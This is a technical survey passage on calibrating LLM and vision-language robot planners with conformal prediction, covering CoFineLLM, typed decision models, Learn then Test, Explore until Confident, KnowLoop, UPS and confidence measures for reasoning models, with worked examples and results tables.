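Conformal prediction normally starts after training has finished, so the training takes no account of how large the prediction sets will be. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, bring the conformal threshold into the training itself:

1. The program computes the threshold $\delta$ from 400 calibration missions, using the model as it currently is.
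2. For each training decision, it finds the probability of the right action, $p_y$, and of the strongest wrong one, $p_r$.
3. If both pass the threshold, the set would contain both and the robot would have to ask, so the program adds a penalty that grows with $p_r$.
4. Training updates the model, and the program recomputes $\delta$ at regular intervals, because the probabilities have changed.

For a single decision, the training loss is

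$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda \, \psi(p_y) \max(p_r - \delta,\, 0),$$

where $\psi(p_y)$ is close to 1 if the right action passes the threshold and close to 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the ordinary one, which rewards probability on the right action. The table gives three invented cases with $\delta = 0.20$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, treating $\psi$ as exactly 0 or 1.

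| Right action | Strongest wrong action | Ordinary loss | Added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.163 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.598 | 0.015 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.303 | 0 |

In the third case, the model is badly wrong, and only the ordinary loss corrects it, because the penalty applies only once the right action is in the set. In practice $\psi$ is a smooth curve, so that training can follow its slope. But the smoothness also means that lowering the probability of the right action reduces the penalty. The ordinary loss has to outweigh this effect, which may be one reason a small $\lambda$ worked best.

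The ordinary loss also keeps training from stalling. Wang and colleagues tried a loss from earlier work on image classifiers that penalizes large sets and sets that omit the right answer, but doesn't include the ordinary loss. The model made no progress because its early predictions were confident and wrong, and small changes to probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed that loss.

### How much the penalty adds

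The tests used Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, in a simulated grid world. The agent had six actions, such as turning left, going forward and picking up an object. Its missions ranged from reaching a ball to putting one object next to another. Wang and colleagues trained on 4,000 missions and tested on 400 others.

Before training, the model needed help at every step, with all six actions in every prediction set. At a 95% target, ordinary training reduced the help rate to 12.7% and the average set size to 1.138 actions. Adding the conformal penalty reduced these further, to 9.7% and 1.109, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training. The next table shows how the penalty's effect depends on the target, for models trained at 95%.

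| Target | Help rate, ordinary | Help rate, CoFineLLM | Missions without help, ordinary | Missions without help, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

The benefit nearly disappears at 96%. A strict target lowers the threshold to cover the calibration missions with the worst scores, and the penalty doesn't directly improve decisions where the right action falls below the threshold. Questions also add up over long missions. At 95% in the table, CoFineLLM asks about fewer than one decision in ten but completes only half of its missions without a question.

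With a target success rate of 85%, CoFineLLM completed 97.0% of missions correctly. The average set size was 1.010 and the help rate was 1.0%, which suggests that every set included the top action. If so, a model whose top action is nearly always right will exceed a low target whatever the threshold.

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained models on 80 missions in a smaller grid with unfamiliar objects: traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. They kept the 95% threshold from the old grid. CoFineLLM asked for help at 6.0% of steps and succeeded in 98.1% of missions, compared with 11.7% and 95.1% after ordinary training. This is encouraging, but the change was mild, since the actions and kinds of mission were the same. The new missions also seem to have been easier, because the ordinary model completed 58.9% of them without help, up from 41.2% in the old grid, although its overall success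 rate fell by 3.6 points.

### Typed decision models

CoFineLLM adapts a text model to one list of actions. Typed decision models, a newer kind of product, accept any list the caller supplies and return a probability for each option. According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), TypeSafe AI announced the first well-known one, Jev, on 15 September 2026. Callers can request a yes-or-no answer, a choice or a score on an ordered scale.

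A language model assigns probabilities to every possible next token, so a program has to pick out those for the option letters and rescale them. A typed decision model scores only the listed options. Laya, an open model of this kind, puts a marker before each option, processes the options and the situation together, and computes one score per marker. A softmax converts these scores to probabilities, all in a single pass. This prevents any probability from going to "Sure" or a stray space, but it also removes a useful check. With a language model, a low total probability on the letters can signal a problem, whereas a typed decision model's probabilities always sum to 1, even if its scores are meaningless.

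The interface reveals little about how a model works inside. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's architecture, and the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes open imitations that read labels from an ordinary language model and inherit its biases towards certain positions and wordings. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) points out that calibration has to be measured separately from the model's structure.

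The developers claim to train for calibration. TypeSafe describes a reinforcement-learning stage for this purpose, and Laya's code rewards the model with proper scoring rules. These rules don't push the model towards certainty, as rewarding only right answers does, but they don't ensure that it is calibrated on new tasks.

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested both models on requests to a voice assistant. Each question listed the correct intent and four others, and the reported results cover 1,000 requests per language.

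| Model | Language | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | English | 96.2% | 0.019 | 0.894 |
| Jev 1.13 | Portuguese | 94.7% | 0.020 | 0.905 |
| Laya, English version | English | 88.7% | 0.059 | 0.869 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | English | 90.1% | 0.232 | 0.884 |
| Laya, multilingual version | Portuguese | 73.1% | 0.110 | 0.825 |
| Laya, multilingual, trained on similar requests | Portuguese | 97.3% | 0.018 | 0.928 |

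Jev was well calibrated here. Laya's typed-decisions version was badly underconfident despite its training, although a fitted temperature of 0.40 reduced its ECE to 0.022. According to TypeSafe's documentation, outcomes with a probability of 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time". In English, Jev was right on 776 of the 780 answers to which it gave a probability of 1.00. This contradicts the documentation if read literally. However, Jev rounds to two decimals, so 1.00 can mean a probability as low as 0.995, which is compatible with the result.

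Jev did worse on other subjects, with an ECE of 0.076 on news headlines, 0.162 on political claims and 0.171 on financial tweets. None of these tasks involves a robot, so the results show how such models behave in general, not how well they would plan. The ECE here also covers only the top option, so it doesn't test whether the other options' probabilities are right, as *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) notes.

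Training on labelled requests gave Laya the highest accuracy in Portuguese, but partly through a shortcut. When Brom removed the request and left only the options, the trained model still picked the right one 42% of the time, compared with 18% before training. It had apparently learned which intents were common. Similarly, a planner trained on one household's history could learn that things usually go in the top drawer, and then put them there even when the person means the other drawer.

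### Accuracy among the cases decided alone

Brom's audit requires a threshold that guarantees that at least, say, 95% of the model's unassisted decisions are right. KnowNo's guarantee instead covers all requests, including those where a person supplies the answer. In the office kitchen, KnowNo met its target, but it acted alone on 33% of requests and planned 13% of all requests wrongly. If every mistake happened when it acted alone, 39% of its unassisted decisions were wrong.

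Chance alone makes such a threshold fail about half the time if it is simply the lowest one at which enough of the accepted calibration answers are right, because the search stops as soon as the sample looks good enough. Learn then Test instead starts from the highest threshold and moves down. At each step it tests whether the accepted answers could plausibly have come from a model whose accuracy is below the target, and stops at the first threshold where it can't rule that out. For a 95% target, it needs at least 59 accepted answers, all of them right, before it can accept any threshold, because $0.95^{59}$ is just below 0.05.

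Brom compared the two methods in 190 evaluations, counting a method as failing if its threshold missed the target in clearly more than 5% of calibration samples. The obvious method failed in 147 evaluations and Learn then Test in none. But Learn then Test requires more questions. With a 99% target in English, Jev could decide 880 of 1,000 requests alone under the obvious method and only 447 under Learn then Test.

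### Why a trained model needs new calibration data

These results hold when new requests resemble the calibration examples, but they failed under fairly small changes. Brom applied thresholds that had met a 95% target on clean English text to text with typing errors. Jev's accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%, but 75% of the thresholds missed the target. Across 51 other languages and regional versions, Jev's ECE never exceeded 0.030, yet the English threshold met the target in only eight. Accepted answers were 96.2% accurate in English, only 1.2 points above the target, and accuracy fell by more than that in most of the other languages.

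Training can make the right action stand out more, so the model asks fewer questions at the same target, and it can bring the probabilities closer to the true frequencies on familiar tasks. But it also changes every score used to set the old threshold, so the developer needs a new one. The developer can't calibrate on the training missions, because the model has already learned their answers and the threshold would come out too high. CoFineLLM repeatedly uses its 400 calibration missions to steer the training, though it doesn't learn their answers, so a fresh set is safer for the final threshold.

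Sometimes new calibration data are more useful than more training. Brom simulated streams of requests that changed partway through and checked the accuracy of unassisted decisions in each later batch of 500. When new kinds of request appeared, a model retrained every 3,000 requests missed its 95% accuracy target in 83% of batches. A model that was never retrained, but whose threshold was reset for every batch using Learn then Test, missed it in 37%. When some labels swapped meanings, the retrained model missed the target in 62% of batches and the other model in 21%. Resetting the threshold required people to label 302 of every 1,000 requests in the first case and 572 in the second, so this protection can require human help on more than half of requests.

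## Vision-language models that judge actions from images

A text planner's option probabilities depend on a written description of the scene, which may be wrong. Ren and colleagues name this as a main limitation of KnowNo, and *LBAP* (2024), a later method that asks for help less often, has the same weakness. *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (2025) compared KnowNo with a model that reads camera images, but had to give KnowNo the true list of objects.

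A vision-language model takes images as well as text and assigns probabilities to the next token, as a text-only model does. A program can therefore give it a photograph with a multiple-choice question and read the probability of each option. These probabilities can reflect uncertainty about what is in the photograph, but only if the model is less confident when it misreads the photograph.

### Searching until one answer is left

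*Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses option probabilities to decide when a robot has seen enough to answer a question. The robot starts at a random place in an unfamiliar building and is asked, for example, "Where did I leave the black suitcase?", with four rooms as options. It reduces its uncertainty by taking more pictures instead of asking a person.

At each stop, the program reads the option probabilities for the current picture. It also asks the model whether it is confident about answering from this view. The probability of "Yes", rescaled so that "Yes" and "No" sum to 1, is the relevance $r$. If $q_i$ is the probability of option $i$, the program eliminates that option when

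$$r(1-q_i) > \tau.$$

A picture can thus eliminate an option only if the picture is relevant and the option looks unlikely. The robot never reconsiders eliminated options, and it stops when one option is left. Conformal prediction sets $\tau$ from complete searches with known answers, using the step at which each correct answer came closest to elimination. The table shows an invented search with $\tau = 0.30$.

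| View | Relevance | Bedroom | Living room | Storage room | Dining room | Options left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty wall | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | All four |
| Dining room, no suitcase | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | Bedroom, living room, storage room |
| Storage room with suitcase | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.01 | Storage room |

In the tests, the model often gave confident answers to views that contained no relevant information, so a robot that relied only on the option probabilities might have stopped at the wall and answered "bedroom".

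The same model also guides the search. The program marks up to three points in the picture with letters and asks the model which direction to explore. It combines the probabilities the model gives each letter with the model's answer on whether any direction is worth exploring, and stores the results on a map. Without either score, the robot searched no better overall than one that explored without the model's advice.

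The tests used HM-EQA, a set of 500 questions about 267 scanned indoor scenes. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, drafted the questions, and the researchers removed those that were too easy or mentioned objects that weren't in the scene. The questions cover the identity, number, presence, state and location of objects. The step limit is three times the square root of the floor area in square metres, so a 400-square-metre floor allows 60 steps.

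With 300 questions for calibration and 200 for testing, the robot reached 58% success using about 71% of the allowed steps. A rule that stopped once relevance passed a fixed threshold needed about 85% of the steps to reach the same success rate. On the 400-square-metre floor, the robot would take about 43 steps instead of 51. A rule based on the entropy of the option probabilities, which is low when one option dominates, did much worse because the model gave one option a high probability even when the view was irrelevant.

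The success rate is low because the model often answered wrongly even when the right object was in view. In one trial with a real robot, the picture showed a "2" on the elevators, but the model got the floor wrong. Across six real-robot trials, the calibrated rule and the relevance rule each led to four correct answers, and the calibrated rule needed fewer steps in two trials. Better vision helped more than a better stopping rule could. Replacing the original model, Prismatic, with GPT-4V raised the success rate with all the allowed steps from 58.4% to 73.9%.

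The guarantee covers only whether the right answer stays on the list. If several answers or none remain at the step limit, the robot picks the most probable option from its most relevant view. That choice can be wrong even when a strict target has kept the right answer on the list.

*CommCP* (2026) uses a simpler rule for teams of robots. A robot accepts an answer when exactly one option's probability, multiplied by the view's relevance, exceeds a threshold the user sets. An irrelevant view can't pass this check either, but the check doesn't combine evidence from several views.

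### Checking whether an action worked

Option probabilities can also help after the robot has acted. *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces KnowLoop, which photographs the scene after each step and asks a vision-language model whether the step succeeded. If the model is too uncertain, a person decides. If the step failed, the robot starts the task again.

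The researchers collected 142 examples of a robot arm moving objects and opening or closing a drawer, of which 72 succeeded and 70 failed. They tried three prompts with LLaVA, an open vision-language model. In the first, they asked the model directly whether the scene matched the expected result. In the second, they had it first describe where the objects were, then answer the same question. In the third, they asked which step should come next and counted the action as successful if the model chose the next step in the plan.

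They then compared three warning signals: the probability of the answer's token, the entropy, and the percentage certainty the model stated in words. The table gives the accuracy on all answers, and the average accuracy as a program discards more and more answers, starting with the least certain. A useless signal would leave the average close to the accuracy on all answers.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Average, token probability | Average, entropy | Accuracy when stating confidence | Average, stated confidence |
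|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.575 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.571 | 0.44 |
| Description first | 0.660 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.590 | 0.50 |
| Next step | 0.292 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.032 | 0.04 |

Filtering by stated confidence made results worse for the two yes-or-no prompts, because discarding the least certain answers tended to remove right ones. LLaVA gave a usable percentage in only 46% to 69% of cases, depending on the prompt. Token probability helped with the direct question but added little when the model described the scene first.

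Entropy and token probability have identical averages for the yes-or-no prompts because, with two options, entropy depends only on the larger probability, so both measures rank the answers identically. Zheng, Feng and colleagues chose entropy for the real robot partly because it did better on a metric with fixed thresholds, but that metric depends on the scale of the uncertainty as well as the ranking.

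In the robot tests, people deliberately moved objects or blocked the arm, so a robot that never checked its work always failed. KnowLoop used LLaVA and asked a person when the entropy exceeded 0.6. If it used natural logarithms, it asked when the more probable answer had a probability below about 0.71.

| Task | Success, GPT-4V alone | Success, LLaVA alone | Success, KnowLoop | Checks decided by a person |
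|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the sponge on the notebook | 10% | 30% | 70% | 28% |
| Put the smartphone in the drawer | 20% | 50% | 80% | 32% |
| Open the drawer | 40% | 10% | 70% | 22% |

KnowLoop did far better, but part of the gain comes from having a person make some of the decisions. A fairer comparison would include a robot that asks for help as often, but at random.

Filtering also can't explain the whole gain. On the drawer-opening task, LLaVA alone judged 25.8% of outcomes correctly. Even if it had been wrong on all of the 22% of checks that went to a person, its accuracy on the rest would have been only about 33%. The reported accuracy is 76%, so the two sets of runs must have differed in other ways.

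### Turning simulated motions into options

KnowNo's options are actions that a planner has written down, and the robot may be unable to carry them out. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, build the options from motions that the robot's controller actually proposes. Their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), works as follows:

1. The controller, trained on human demonstrations, proposes ten motions.
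2. A world model, a network that predicts future camera images, simulates the result of each motion.
3. A vision-language model describes each result in words, such as "the robot places the cup in the left bin". The program merges descriptions with the same meaning and adds a "none of the above" option.
4. A second model scores the options against the person's instruction, and a conformal threshold selects the prediction set.
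5. If only one motion remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the person a question, rewrites the instruction using the answer and scores the options again. If only "none" remains, the person takes over and corrects the motion by remote control.

The corrections train a small additional network that adjusts the controller's motions. This changes the options the robot will see, so the developer has to recalibrate the threshold.

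The scoring step tries to prevent the model from settling on one reading of an ambiguous instruction. It lists possible intentions, estimates how likely each one is, and scores the options separately for each intention. If $\theta$ is an intention, the final score of option $y$ is

$$P(y) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

Suppose a person asks a robot to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", and all ten simulated motions use the right-hand hole. If the model is asked directly, it may put nearly all its probability on that option. If it instead assigns a probability of 0.7 to the person being right-handed and 0.3 to left-handed, and puts 0.95 on the option that fits each case, the right-hand hole gets 0.68 and "none" gets 0.32. With a threshold of 0.30, both options would pass, so the robot would ask the person.

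In the main experiments, these scores are numbers that the model writes out, not option probabilities. Yuan and colleagues also tried the probabilities of the first answer token, with a temperature of 4. These probabilities were often so concentrated on particular options that the prediction set excluded other valid ones. With the intention step, they worked reasonably well on the real robot's cup-placing task, but still worse than the written scores.

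This seems to contradict the KnowLoop result, but the tests differed. KnowLoop asked LLaVA how certain it was of one answer. UPS asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer Google model, to assign scores totaling 1 across several options. UPS also instructed the model to split the score evenly between equally likely options and to avoid values of exactly 0 or 1. Those instructions may account for some of the better calibration.

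### Why every suitable option has to be in the set

When several options are acceptable, KnowNo's calibration uses the one with the highest probability. UPS uses the one with the lowest. If $Y^*$ is the set of suitable options, the two scores for a single decision are

$$s_{\text{KnowNo}} = 1 - \max_{y \in Y^*} P(y), \qquad s_{\text{UPS}} = 1 - \min_{y \in Y^*} P(y).$$

Suppose the instruction is "put the cup in a bin", and the model gives the left bin a probability of 0.80 and the right bin 0.15. Both bins fit the instruction. KnowNo's score uses the more likely bin (1 − 0.80 = 0.20), and UPS's uses the less likely one (1 − 0.15 = 0.85). With a probability threshold of 0.50, only the left bin enters the set. This satisfies KnowNo's rule, and the robot uses the left bin without asking, even though the person may have a particular bin in mind. UPS's rule counts this case as covered only if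 the threshold is 0.15 or lower, so that both bins enter the set and the robot asks.

For tasks with several decisions, UPS also takes the lowest value across the task, as KnowNo does. Conformal prediction then produces sets that contain all the suitable options at the target rate.

The calibration data kept the stricter rule from making the robot ask about everything. Half of the 80 examples were ambiguous between two outcomes. Two options can't both have a probability above 0.5, so every ambiguous example scored at least 0.5, and nearly all scored below 0.7. For a target of 85%, the rule uses the 69th smallest score, which puts the probability threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. When a clear request gives one option more than 0.7, no other option can pass.

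This separation would be harder with four suitable bins. At least one of them would have a probability of 0.25 or less, so the threshold would have to fall, and more of the clear requests would trigger questions.

The rule can also make the robot ask needless questions when the person doesn't care which option it chooses. If two identical bowls produce the same description, merging the duplicates helps because it leaves the robot with only one option.

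### Cups, blocks and square nuts

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on placing a cup in one of two bins, inserting a block into one of two holes, and, in simulation, placing a square nut on a peg with the nut's handle facing left or right. Each test set had 20 clear instructions and 20 ambiguous ones. The controller could not carry out some of the clear instructions because none of its ten motions would do what the person wanted.

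They combined three ways of scoring options (direct scores, scores after step-by-step reasoning, and scores by intention) with three ways of building the set of options (conformal prediction, Simple Set and adaptive prediction sets). Conformal prediction with scores by intention gave the best balance between covering the suitable options and avoiding needless questions. With step-by-step reasoning, the robot often asked questions in nearly every case. The evidence on recognising impossible tasks is limited because each task had only five or six such test cases.

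The experiments compared the success rates of UPS, the controller alone, and Forewarn, an earlier method that also chooses among simulated motions but doesn't calibrate its confidence. In the cup task, Forewarn improved success by 45 percentage points on clear instructions but only 15 on ambiguous ones. Asking questions added another 15 points on ambiguous instructions, and training on the corrections added 15 more. Each 15-point gain is three trials out of 20, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The final success rate across both kinds of instruction was 85%.

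UPS also needed less physical help than two other ways of collecting corrections. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and decides when to intervene. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot requests help when several copies of its controller disagree. The table gives the average share of steps that needed a person.

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
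| Block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulated nut | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

UPS counts a question as a single step, however long the person takes to answer. This makes sense if answering a question is much easier than steering the arm, but it favours UPS, and the difference from HG-DAgger on the block task is small.

### Errors that the probabilities miss

The guarantee for UPS assumes that the simulations are right and the descriptions are correct and complete. If the world model shows the block going into the hole but the real block catches on the edge, the vision-language model can choose the right description with high confidence and the robot will still fail. Calibration doesn't correct this when people label the options from their descriptions, because this case counts as covered. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower success on the block and nut tasks to the difficulty of simulating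 precise contact.

A description can also leave out an important detail. If one motion puts a plastic bowl in the microwave and another puts in a metal one, but both descriptions mention only "a bowl", the program merges them into one option. The robot then acts without asking and may pick the metal bowl.

The right choice may also be missing from the list. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) tests robots that ask which object in a picture a person means. Its conformal methods beat both KnowNo and stated confidence at every limit on the number of questions. But the version that compares objects within the whole image considers only the top five, which held back its results when it could ask more questions. Judging each object separately removed this restriction but was slightly less efficient.

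*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measures uncertainty about the picture separately from uncertainty about the plan, so that a driving robot can take another picture before it plans. Taking new pictures when the perception score was below 0.7 raised the average score from 0.842 to 0.936. After further training, four of the planner's 50 plans broke traffic rules, and a separate score for the plan flagged all four.

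The perception score can still be high when the model is confidently wrong. It is the share of calibration objects whose true label got a higher probability than the model's second choice in the new picture. If the model gives a pedestrian 0.97 for "traffic sign" and 0.03 for "pedestrian", the score is high and the robot doesn't look again. Bhatt and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound on the chance of being right, but the conformal guarantee requires an error level chosen in advance, and their error level changes with each picture.

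A developer could make UPS's calibration account for simulation and description errors by labelling each motion according to what it does on the real robot. The robot would have to carry out every candidate motion from the same starting position. With ten motions and 80 calibration examples, calibrating just one stage of the task could take 800 runs.

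## Reasoning models and other measures of confidence

Most of the planners described so far chose a letter immediately or after a short explanation. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and developers can't get token probabilities from some of them. A developer using a reasoning model needs to know whether the probability of its final letter is still informative, and what other measure could replace that probability.

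### Twenty open models and four prompts

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested up to 20 open-weight models from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Qwen, Google and DeepSeek. Another version of the study is titled *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. The models included base, chat-tuned and reasoning models, in several cases from the same family.

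The 25,316 questions came from four multiple-choice tests. MMLU mostly requires recalling facts, while ARC-Challenge and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K require several steps of reasoning. GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, which experts wrote so that the answers would be hard to look up.

The researchers tried four prompts, each with three worked examples, and measured how much probability the models gave to the four letters in total.

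| Kind of model | Instructions, then "Correct Answer:" | No instructions, then "The correct answer is" | Instructions, then "The label of the correct answer choice is" | Instructions to put the letter between tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Chat-tuned | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Reasoning | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.002 |

They used the first prompt for the main test because it had the highest average. But the base models gave the letters more than twice as much probability with the second prompt, so a comparison of base and chat-tuned models using the first prompt is not quite even.

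In the main test, the program blocked every token except A, B, C and D, which rescaled the four probabilities to sum to 1. The raw probabilities mostly reflected how well a model had understood the format, although Müller and colleagues had expected them to carry extra information about its general uncertainty. Rescaling clearly improved the calibration of a Mistral base model. These results support using option probabilities, but blocking other tokens means that even a model that has misunderstood the task produces a valid letter.

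Reasoning models often gave no usable letter without this restriction. Mistral's reasoning model, Magistral, gave none on 34% of the questions, and Qwen3 30B's reasoning version gave none on 25%. Some models stopped following the format after thousands of tokens, and others hit the limit of 4,096 tokens while still reasoning. Restricting the answer and raising the limit to 10,240 tokens fixed nearly all of Qwen3's failures. Magistral still kept reasoning, so the researchers cut it off at 4,096 tokens and added a sentence saying it would now give a single letter. A robot's developer would need a similar rule, or could have the robot ask for help whenever the planner runs out of tokens.

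### Collapse onto one letter

Chat training usually raised the expected calibration error (ECE), as OpenAI had found with GPT-4, but by different amounts in different models. It changed the distribution of probabilities more consistently. Most chat-tuned models, with a few exceptions among Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter for most questions. Müller and colleagues call this polarization.

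The ECE was also much higher on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU. Müller and colleagues conclude that token probabilities can be reliable when a model recalls facts but become overconfident when it has to reason. Collapsed models have a simpler explanation. If a model always gives its chosen letter a probability close to 1, its ECE is roughly its error rate. The ECE would be about 0.05 on a test where the model gets 95% right and 0.50 on one where it gets 50% right, even though its confidence is equally uninformative on both. The prompt also told the models not to explain their answers, so those without built-in reasoning had to solve multi-step problems in a single step, which probably lowered their accuracy.

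Müller and colleagues illustrate the problem with two of their own calibration plots. Accuracy clearly rises with confidence in the first plot but has no meaningful relationship to it in the second, yet the second has a lower (better) ECE and only a slightly worse AUROC. The AUROC may be nearly as good because it depends only on how the confidence values are ranked, and 0.9999 still ranks above 0.99.

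They argue that adjusting the temperature can't repair a collapsed distribution, because the remaining differences between logits are mostly noise. They didn't test this, and it seems too pessimistic as a general rule. In the math tests by Ma and colleagues, a fitted temperature greatly reduced the ECE of a very overconfident Llama model, and Plaut and colleagues found that overconfident chat models can still rank right answers above wrong ones. But if the differences in a particular model are noise, a temperature can only lower its confidence to match its average accuracy, and that confidence still wouldn't show when the robot should ask.

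Reasoning didn't always prevent the collapse. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Magistral also put nearly all their probability on one letter, while the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models spread theirs more widely and were better calibrated. Müller and colleagues observe that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 tend to go through several options and recall relevant facts in their reasoning, whereas gpt-oss and Magistral seem to commit to one option. The difference correlated more with the provider than with the model's size or architecture, so they suspect that it comes from training.

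This is an observational comparison of six reasoning models, whose providers differ in training data, methods and much else. Magistral's result also comes largely from reasoning that the researchers cut short. The most useful comparison may be between Llama 3.3 70B and the DeepSeek model of the same size, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on reasoning text. If the DeepSeek model still spreads its probability across the options and Llama 3.3 doesn't, the underlying network can't fully explain the difference. But the DeepSeek model also reasons before it answers, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the reasoning.

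### A letter that the reasoning has already given away

A reasoning model's text usually names the answer before the final letter. Once the model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is by far the most likely continuation, whether or not the reasoning was sound, so its probability mainly measures how clearly the text points to C. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared token probabilities with the confidence that models stated in words. They had published their plan in advance and kept to it, but warned that the token probabilities were biased.

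As with the explanations in introspective planning, a planner may be nearly certain of one bowl after one run of reasoning and nearly certain of the other after the next. When the planner is this certain of its final letter in each run, averaging the letters' probabilities over many runs gives almost the same result as counting how often it chooses each bowl. Nearly all the useful information is then in how the answers vary between runs.

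### Stated confidence, P(True) and agreement

Müller and colleagues compared such counting with three other measures in 12 chat-tuned and reasoning models. They took 250 questions from each of eight tests, five multiple-choice and three arithmetic, and sampled ten responses to each prompt, for a total of 685,000 responses. To avoid position bias in the multiple-choice tests, they had the model reason about each option separately and decide whether it was correct.

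| Measure | How it works | Extra work per answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model writes the probability that its answer is right | One short reply | Little or no relationship with accuracy in chat-tuned models, somewhat better in reasoning models |
| P(True) | A program reads the probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | One token | No meaningful relationship with accuracy |
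| Agreement | A program counts how many of ten responses reach the same answer | Nine more full responses | Strong relationship with accuracy |
| Claim-conditioned probability | A second model checks whether likely alternatives to each token would change the meaning | Comparisons for every token | Close to 0 for long answers |

Stated confidence clustered on a few high values. The gpt-oss models did best on this measure, especially on GPQA and SciBench, a set of college science problems, even though their option probabilities had collapsed. A model can therefore do poorly on one measure of confidence and better on another.

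P(True) was close to 1 for most answers in several models. Kadavath and colleagues got much better results in 2022, but they used base models and showed them worked examples of how to judge an answer. Müller and colleagues suggest that the model may already be committed to one line of reasoning when it is asked about its answer. If so, P(True) has the same weakness as the probability of the final letter.

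Claim-conditioned probability multiplies the confidences of all the tokens, so a long response can get a low overall confidence even when the confidence in each token is high. For example, a response of 500 tokens with a confidence of 0.99 each gets an overall confidence of $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$.

Agreement worked well on both kinds of test, and answers varied more on the harder questions, as they should. But the multiple-choice result is for yes-or-no verdicts on each option. Three of every four options are wrong, so a model that rejects every option is right 75% of the time. Good calibration on these verdicts doesn't guarantee that the option with the most support is right at the same rate.

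According to Müller and colleagues, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) sampled short answers and grouped them by meaning. It found that base models were calibrated when they answered directly or in one sentence, but that step-by-step reasoning and instruction tuning each broke this calibration. Müller and colleagues, however, found good calibration in instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step. The two studies used different tasks and ways of counting answers, so agreement among sampled answers, like any other measure, needs testing on the planner's own tasks.

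It is also expensive because it uses many tokens. On GPQA, chat-tuned models wrote an average of 1,123 tokens per response and reasoning models 4,194. The reasoning version of Qwen3 averaged 6,827, so judging four options ten times each took about 273,000 tokens per question. For a robot that considers five actions, judging each action ten times at 500 tokens per judgement would take 25,000 tokens per decision. The program can run the judgements at the same time, but this doesn't reduce the number of tokens that must be paid for.

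Ten samples also give little information about unlikely options. An option that the planner would choose 5% of the time does not appear in any of the ten samples in about 60% of decisions ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). KnowNo's Ensemble Set had this problem even with 20 runs. Agreement between samples is therefore better for deciding whether the most common choice is safe than for building prediction sets with a strict target.

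Judging each option separately has the same advantage for planning as P(True), though, because the model can accept both bowls when they are identical. The share of judgements that accept an action also doesn't depend on the probability of a single token after the reasoning.

### A more favourable result for stated confidence

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. The models wrote some reasoning, chose an answer and, on multiple-choice questions, stated a probability for every option. Averaged over all the tests, their stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

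They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The table shows the effect for a chat-tuned model and partly for a reasoning model.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems from a law school exam | GPT-4o | 36.1% | 85.6% | 0.50 |
| Logic problems from a law school exam | o3 | 96.5% | 81.5% | 0.15 |
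| Reading comprehension | GPT-4o | 93.1% | 79.4% | 0.15 |
| Reading comprehension | o3 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 0.22 |
| Science questions | GPT-4o | 96.9% | 92.0% | 0.05 |
| Science questions | o3 | 98.1% | 82.7% | 0.15 |

GPT-4o was more confident on the logic problems than on reading comprehension, although it got most of the logic problems wrong. A robot that relied on this confidence would ask for help too rarely on difficult requests and too often on easy ones. o3 was underconfident on all three tests. The logic results come from only 86 questions, because the researchers excluded any question that one or more models had not answered in a usable form.

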